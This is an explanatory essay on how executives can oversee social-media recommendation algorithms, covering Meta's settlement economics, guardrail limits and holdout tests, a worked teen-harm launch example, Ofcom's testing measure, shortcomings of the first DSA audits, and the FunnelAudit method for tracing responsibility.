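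But the company's penalty has to be larger than its gain. In *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger*, Hong (2026) puts Meta's main settlement with the states at 1.17% of its $1.46 trillion market value. If making the feed safer in earlier years would have permanently reduced that value by 2%, shareholders would have lost about $29 billion, so keeping the feed as it was and paying the settlement would have been cheaper for them. Nobody outside Meta knows the cost of a safer feed, which could be much lower.

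The settlement alone also understates the risk that Meta faced. Urosevic puts the company's maximum exposure in the case at $1.4 trillion. A court was unlikely to award anything close to that, but even a 3% chance of it would be an expected loss of $42 billion. The Irish Times' *Investors shrug, but Meta’s $17bn payout comes with a reputational cost* (2026) attributes some value to the certainty that the settlement brought. If investors were relieved, executives whose wealth is in shares had little reason to regret the decisions that led to the settlement.

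Shareholders bear the cost of the settlement, and *A flawed system and one man's hubris cost Meta shareholders $17 billion* (Behar, 2026) blames Zuckerberg and the system that leaves him in control. Zuckerberg owns about 14% of the company, so his own share of the full settlement would be about $2.4 billion. That is far more than any regulator has fined an executive over an algorithm. But it is only about 1% of the value of his holding, so a 1% rise in the share price would offset it.

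Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning also has a gap, because the worst a company can usually do to a manager is dismiss them and withhold or recover some pay. If the harm is much larger than that, the manager may still take the risk, so penalties that the state imposes directly can add deterrence. They can add more where the manager has left before the company pays, or where the board cannot discipline a founder. Prison and bans from senior jobs have the further advantage that insurance cannot absorb them. These penalties are too severe for an honest misjudgment about a ranking weight, but could be fair for an executive who hid evidence of serious harm.

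## How can an executive supervise a system without understanding its code?

An executive can supervise a recommendation algorithm without reading its code by deciding what it should increase, setting limits on harm before anyone tests a change, having people outside the product team check the results, and making sure staff can quickly undo a launch. But the executive has to rely on numbers that other people choose and collect, so much of the job is finding out what those numbers don't measure.

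### What to understand and what to delegate

An executive who approves changes to a feed should be able to explain what the ranking score rewards, who might be hurt, what the company's tests could miss, and how staff would stop the system. Specialists can deal with the rest, such as the type of model and how engineers train it.

A technical detail matters to an executive if it could change a decision. The number of parameters in the model rarely matters. But the executive needs to know if the model can't tell 13-year-olds from adults who watch the same videos, because a safeguard for teenagers may then not work.

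Some technical facts matter only in an emergency. Knight Capital's staff, for example, made its runaway orders worse while trying to stop them. The chief executive could not have found the fault, but could have asked beforehand when staff had last practised returning to the old version of the software.

### Before and after a launch

The process starts with a written objective. If the product team at a video app wants to give predicted viewing time more weight, it writes a page stating what the change should increase, why users would benefit, who might be worse off and which alternatives it rejected.

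The reasons for a rising metric matter because the rise can be bad news. In 2012, Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft described a bug that gave some users of the search engine Bing very poor results during an experiment. People had to search again and clicked on more advertisements, so searches per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%. A team aiming only to increase searches would have counted the bug as a success.

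The executive then sets the limits for the guardrail metrics before the test starts, because people who have already seen a good result can usually find a reason to raise a limit slightly. Each limit needs a measure, a group of users, the largest acceptable change, and the name of the person who can grant an exception. No experiment can show whether a 3% increase in reports of harmful videos is acceptable, so an analyst shouldn't have to decide that alone.

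A/B tests mostly capture immediate reactions. To detect slower effects, the company can keep a holdout group, a small random share of users who stay on the old version for months after everyone else has switched. Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang showed in *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015) that people gradually learn to ignore advertisements if they see too many poor ones, an effect that short tests miss. Google then halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages. Facebook's analysts reported in 2022 that sending people fewer notifications reduced their use of the app at first but increased it in the long run.

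Holdouts have weaknesses too. A group of 1% may be too small to reveal a rare harm, and its members still see videos by creators who have adapted to the new ranking. If the change improves the feed, the company has also kept some people on a worse one.

People who did not build the change, and whose bonuses do not depend on it, should then try to find its faults. American bank regulators called this "effective challenge" in 2011 guidance and wrote that it depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Since May 2024 the Prudential Regulation Authority has expected British banks that use their own models to calculate capital to have independent validation and to make a senior manager responsible for the whole process. At a platform, validators could repeat the analysis from the raw data and look for harms that the product team did not measure. They will have little influence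 if they report to the head of product.

The executive records the decision on another page, with the result for each limit, the validators' opinion, the reasons and a date for reviewing the change. Anyone who disagrees should write their objection in their own words, because the people who won the argument may understate it.

After the launch, staff watch for sudden changes in complaints and other measures. The engineer on duty should be able to restore the old version at any hour without asking anyone, but turning the new version back on should require a senior person's approval. Alarms work well for sudden failures, such as those caused by a missing minus sign, but a harm that grows by a fraction of a percent each week may never set one off. The executive therefore needs to compare the holdout group with everyone else on the review date.

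### A launch decision with numbers

In this invented example, the app tests the new weight for two weeks, showing each version of the feed to a million teenagers. Viewing time rises by 2%. Teenagers' reports of harmful content rise by 6%, which is above the 3% limit the executive had set. No teenager makes more than one report.

| Group | Teenagers per version | Reports, old weight | Reports, new weight | Change |
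|---|---|---|---|---|
| All teenagers | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,600 | +6% |
| Had often watched dieting videos | 100,000 | 3,000 | 3,450 | +15% |
| All others | 900,000 | 7,000 | 7,150 | +2% |

The executive should ask how much of the 6% could be chance. With this many reports, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.1% to 8.9%, so the true increase is probably above the limit.

A smaller test could have hidden the problem. With 100,000 teenagers per version and the same rates, the test would have produced 1,000 reports under the old weight and 1,060 under the new one. The interval would have run from a 3% fall to a 16% rise, and the team could truthfully have reported "no statistically significant increase". To prevent this, the executive can require the whole interval to be below the limit before a launch, which gives the team a reason to run a test large enough to detect harm.

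The product manager may point out that teenagers also watched 2% more, so some increase in reports was likely. That is fair, but reports per hour watched still rose by about 3.9% (1.06 ÷ 1.02). The executive had also set the limit for total reports, and changing the measure after seeing the result would defeat the purpose of setting it in advance.

The average hides a large difference between groups. Teenagers who had often watched dieting videos made 15% more reports, while the increase among the others was within the limit. If analysts check 20 groups, about one will show a "significant" change by chance even if the new weight has no effect, so the team should name the groups most at risk before the test. The interval for the dieting-video group is about 10 to 21%, so its increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

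Whether the effect is growing also matters. Suppose reports were 4% higher in the first week and 8% higher in the second. The increase between weeks could be chance, since each week's figure is uncertain by about four percentage points either way. But if it is a trend, the two-week average understates what will happen after launch. Another two weeks of testing would help to show whether it is.

Reports are also an imperfect measure of harm. A teenager with an eating disorder may want more of the videos that are making them ill and never report one. The executive should ask validators to examine feeds from the dieting group, including long runs of similar videos, and to survey some of the teenagers. A two-week test still can't show whether the algorithm's new weight causes illness a year later.

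On these results, the executive should not launch the new weight for teenagers. If the app has 20 million teenage users, the change would produce about 12,000 more reports every two weeks. In return, a teenager who watches for an hour a day would watch for 72 seconds more. The company could launch the weight for adults if their guardrails held, though some teenagers claim to be adults. It could also test a version for teenagers that limits how many dieting videos appear in a row.

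An executive could still have a good reason to exceed the limit, for example if the change also greatly reduced contact between teenagers and predatory adults. The launch record should then state that reason and name whoever accepted the additional harm.

### Ofcom's measure on testing

British regulation already recommends part of this process. Ofcom's first codes on illegal content came into force in March 2025, according to the UK government's *Explanatory memorandum*. Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a consolidated draft that also includes amendments not yet in force, contains a measure on testing recommender systems, ICU E1. This measure applies to services that test ranking changes on their users and have a medium or high risk of at least two listed kinds of illegal harm, such as terrorism, hate and encouraging suicide.

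These services should find out whether a change would make British users more likely to encounter illegal content. During the test, they count the posts that they judge illegal after a complaint or that break their rules against such content. For each post, they record the number of views and the number of different people who saw it. Suppose both versions of a feed contain 200 illegal videos, but people see them 2 million times under the old version and 3 million times under the new one. Counting only the videos would miss this effect of the ranking.

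The test must last long enough for complaints to arrive. The company should also keep a log of each test, with the safety results, a description of each version and the decision on which one to use. Staff who work on the recommender system should have access to this log and consult it before making later changes.

The log would be useful to an investigator, but ICU E1 sets no limit on how much worse a new version may be. It does not require the log to record who made the decision, why, or whether anyone objected, and it does not require the log to be sent to the board. It also does not cover lawful dieting videos or illegal posts that nobody complains about. The 5Rights Foundation's *Holes not fixed* also objects that the largest and riskiest companies do not always have to include product-test results in their risk assessments. An executive could fill most of these gaps by adding a few lines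 to the log.

### What auditors have found about ranking

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors must have expertise in algorithms and access to the relevant data, so their reports might give an executive an outside check that the product team cannot provide.

The first DSA audit reports, published in late 2024, contained little about whether feeds were safe. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) points out that EY's audit of YouTube expressly gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn had similar disclaimers. EY also let Meta interpret unclear terms in the law, so it judged Facebook partly by Meta's own definitions.

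KPMG also gave no opinion on TikTok's main duties to assess and reduce serious risks, because the European Commission was already investigating them. In November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached these duties. Its concern was repeated exposure to videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) notes that the finding has implications for other platforms with similar feeds.

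The auditors who examined ranking mostly checked whether users could change their settings. YouTube's auditor compared recommendations before and after a settings change. Chapman's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (2025) considers this the most robust of the approaches used. X's auditor had planned more substantial tests but lacked the resources to carry them out.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) studied the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. TikTok's auditor, KPMG, could not confirm that the platform's settings had worked throughout the year, because it lacked evidence about all the changes to the recommender systems. The paper found that TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while YouTube got positive ones for claims without supporting statistics. An executive who only counts negative conclusions could therefore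 prefer the less candid auditor.

Auditors also depend on the companies that hire them. In the first year of audits, only FTI Consulting, which audited X, gave negative opinions on compliance with the duties to assess and reduce serious risks. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties and then hired BDO, which gave no opinion on duties under investigation. X may have had other reasons for the change, and rotating auditors can be healthy. But other auditors could reasonably conclude that they might lose a client by criticizing it.

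The share of positive audit opinions rose from 72% in the first year to 79% in the second, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%, according to KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026). Platforms may have improved, but KPMG is one of the auditors. Each year's positive, positive-with-comments and negative opinions add up to 100%, so the figures appear to leave out the duties on which auditors gave no opinion.

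Some auditors still contradict their clients. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that in the third round, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. However, the platforms' own risk assessments give auditors and outsiders little to measure. *DSA Risk Assessment*, a review of the second round by the civil-society groups Liberties and EPD, found no baseline figures or amplification rates.

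Solarova and colleagues recommend that auditors create accounts that imitate users and record what the feed shows them. An auditor could, for example, set up accounts for imaginary 14-year-olds, have some of them linger on dieting videos and count how many more appear. This would not show whether real teenagers become ill, but auditors would depend less on the platform's own description of its software. An earlier study found such descriptions unreliable, because TikTok had explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain test accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything.

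### Tracing one recommendation with FunnelAudit

An executive may also need to know which part of the system caused a particular recommendation and who is in charge of that part. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find out. In its test system, nine sources nominate items for a user, a fixed rule combines the nominations, and a ranking model chooses the ten items to display.

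The reviewers first write an "accountability contract" that identifies the disputed item and lists the parts of the system under review. For each part, it gives the owner and the one change that reviewers may make, usually switching the part off. Software then reruns the recommendation with every combination of these changes, recalculating all the later steps they affect.

Suppose four sources each nominate a video of a dangerous stunt. Switching off any one of them leaves the video in the feed, so each owner can say that their source made no difference. This is a small version of the problem of many hands. FunnelAudit switches off three sources, confirms that the video is still there, and then switches off the fourth, which removes it. The fourth source is therefore responsible, with a score of

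1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before this one matters. Here k is 3, so the score is 1/4, and the same reasoning gives the other three sources 1/4 each. A source that could remove the video by itself would score 1.

A source can even affect the rank of an item it never nominated. For one user in the tests, the film *Mary Poppins* ranked 15th and missed the top ten. Switching off one source that had not nominated the film changed nothing on its own. But when three other sources were already off, switching off this source moved the film up to sixth, because it had been supporting the film's competitors.

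Li and colleagues tested 258,809 cases from public data on film ratings, beauty products and online shopping, and found at least one responsible part in 4 to 16% of them. In the rest, the item had not appeared and none of the permitted changes would have made it appear. Switching off parts one at a time, the obvious way to investigate, found at most 7.5% of the responsible parts that the full method identified. A separately written program reproduced more than 9 million of the simulated outcomes exactly, so the calculations appear reliable.

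It is less clear how well the method would work on a large platform. Nine sources require 512 reruns for each request, and each additional source doubles the number, so twenty would require more than a million. The public data also did not identify real owners, so the researchers assigned invented roles.

The tests did not cover the ranking model, which is the biggest limitation for supervising executives. They covered only the sources and, in one version, the rule that divides places among them. If a stunt video ranks high because an executive chose to maximise viewing time, this version of FunnelAudit would point to the owners of the sources that nominated it. Li and colleagues write that a contract could also include the ranking model. An executive could ask engineers to add the previous ranking weights as a permitted change, which would show whether the latest launch decision made the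 difference. The method doesn't determine blame or legal liability, so someone would still have to judge whether the decision was reasonable.

### When good numbers mislead

Subordinates usually choose which figures reach an executive, and they may choose flattering ones without lying. Instagram's claim that more than 90% of teenagers kept "Take a Break" on was accurate but left out how few had turned it on. An executive can counter this by letting the safety team choose some of the measures, reading a random sample of complaints, and regularly scrolling through the feeds of test accounts set up as teenagers.

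A measure also becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve it, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. A team that must keep user reports below a limit could make the feed safer or move the report button to a menu where fewer people will find it. A second measure that the team can't easily influence, such as an outside survey, can help. If reports fall but teenagers describe just as many bad experiences, someone should check whether reporting has become harder.

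A dashboard can be wrong even when nobody is trying to deceive. In January 2012 a trading unit at JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model of how much it could lose in a day, and its reported risk fell by about half. The bank's inquiry found that a spreadsheet had divided by the sum of two figures instead of their average, which made the risk look smaller. The bank's reviewers had been under pressure to approve the model quickly. The unit lost more than $6 billion that year. Even without understanding the formula, an executive could have asked why the reported risk had halved when the traders' positions had not.

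### Would mandatory training help?

Article 20 of the NIS2 directive, the EU's main law on cybersecurity in important industries, requires members of management bodies to take enough training to identify risks and assess how their organisation manages them. They must also approve and oversee its security measures, and member states must make it possible to hold them liable for certain failures. Germany's lawmakers considered training every three years regular enough.

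NIS2 covers social networks, so their directors may have to learn about cybersecurity, but the directive doesn't require them to learn how their feeds affect teenagers. Ofcom's code recommends compliance training for some staff, which is different from teaching directors to question an experiment.

There is little direct evidence on whether training improves directors' decisions, but research on employees is discouraging. In an eight-month study of about 19,500 staff at UC San Diego Health, training reduced the rate at which people fell for simulated phishing emails by only 1.7%. Recognising a fake email in a busy inbox is a different task from reviewing a launch, but the result is a reason not to expect much from a short online course.

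Training could help executives who don't know that a test may be too small to detect harm, but it would do little for those who would rather not find harm because of the pay and liability concerns already described. A useful course would check whether executives notice a hidden flaw, such as a missing subgroup, in a realistic test report. Training would also make it harder for them to claim later that they didn't know what a short test could miss.

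### What the records show later

Suppose two executives receive the results of the worked example. One replies "Great numbers, ship it". The other keeps the old weight for teenagers, asks for a longer test of a revised version, and launches the revision when it meets every limit. A year later, researchers find that both feeds harmed some teenagers in a way that no test had measured.

The second executive can produce the limits, the validators' report, and an engineer's objection with its written answer. These records show that the executive looked for harm and responded to what the tests found. The first executive's email shows only that they approved a change that broke their own limit. The second executive's records also protect the engineer who objected, because without them the company could later blame the people who built the change.

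Evidence of this kind helped John Pottage, who ran the British wealth-management business of the Swiss bank UBS. The Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, tried to fine him £100,000 over poor controls there, arguing that he should have ordered a thorough overhaul sooner. In 2012 a tribunal reviewed what he had done since taking the job and cleared him because the regulator had not proved that his steps were unreasonable. At TSB, by contrast, the paperwork counted against Carlos Abarca because it showed that he had little basis for the assurance he had given the board.

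Executives may respond by writing less down. A lawyer might advise them to discuss doubts by phone, since a written warning can become evidence in a lawsuit. A company can make this harder by using release software that blocks any significant ranking change without a completed record. The executive could still fill in the record carelessly or add reasons afterwards, so the software should also date each entry and keep earlier versions.
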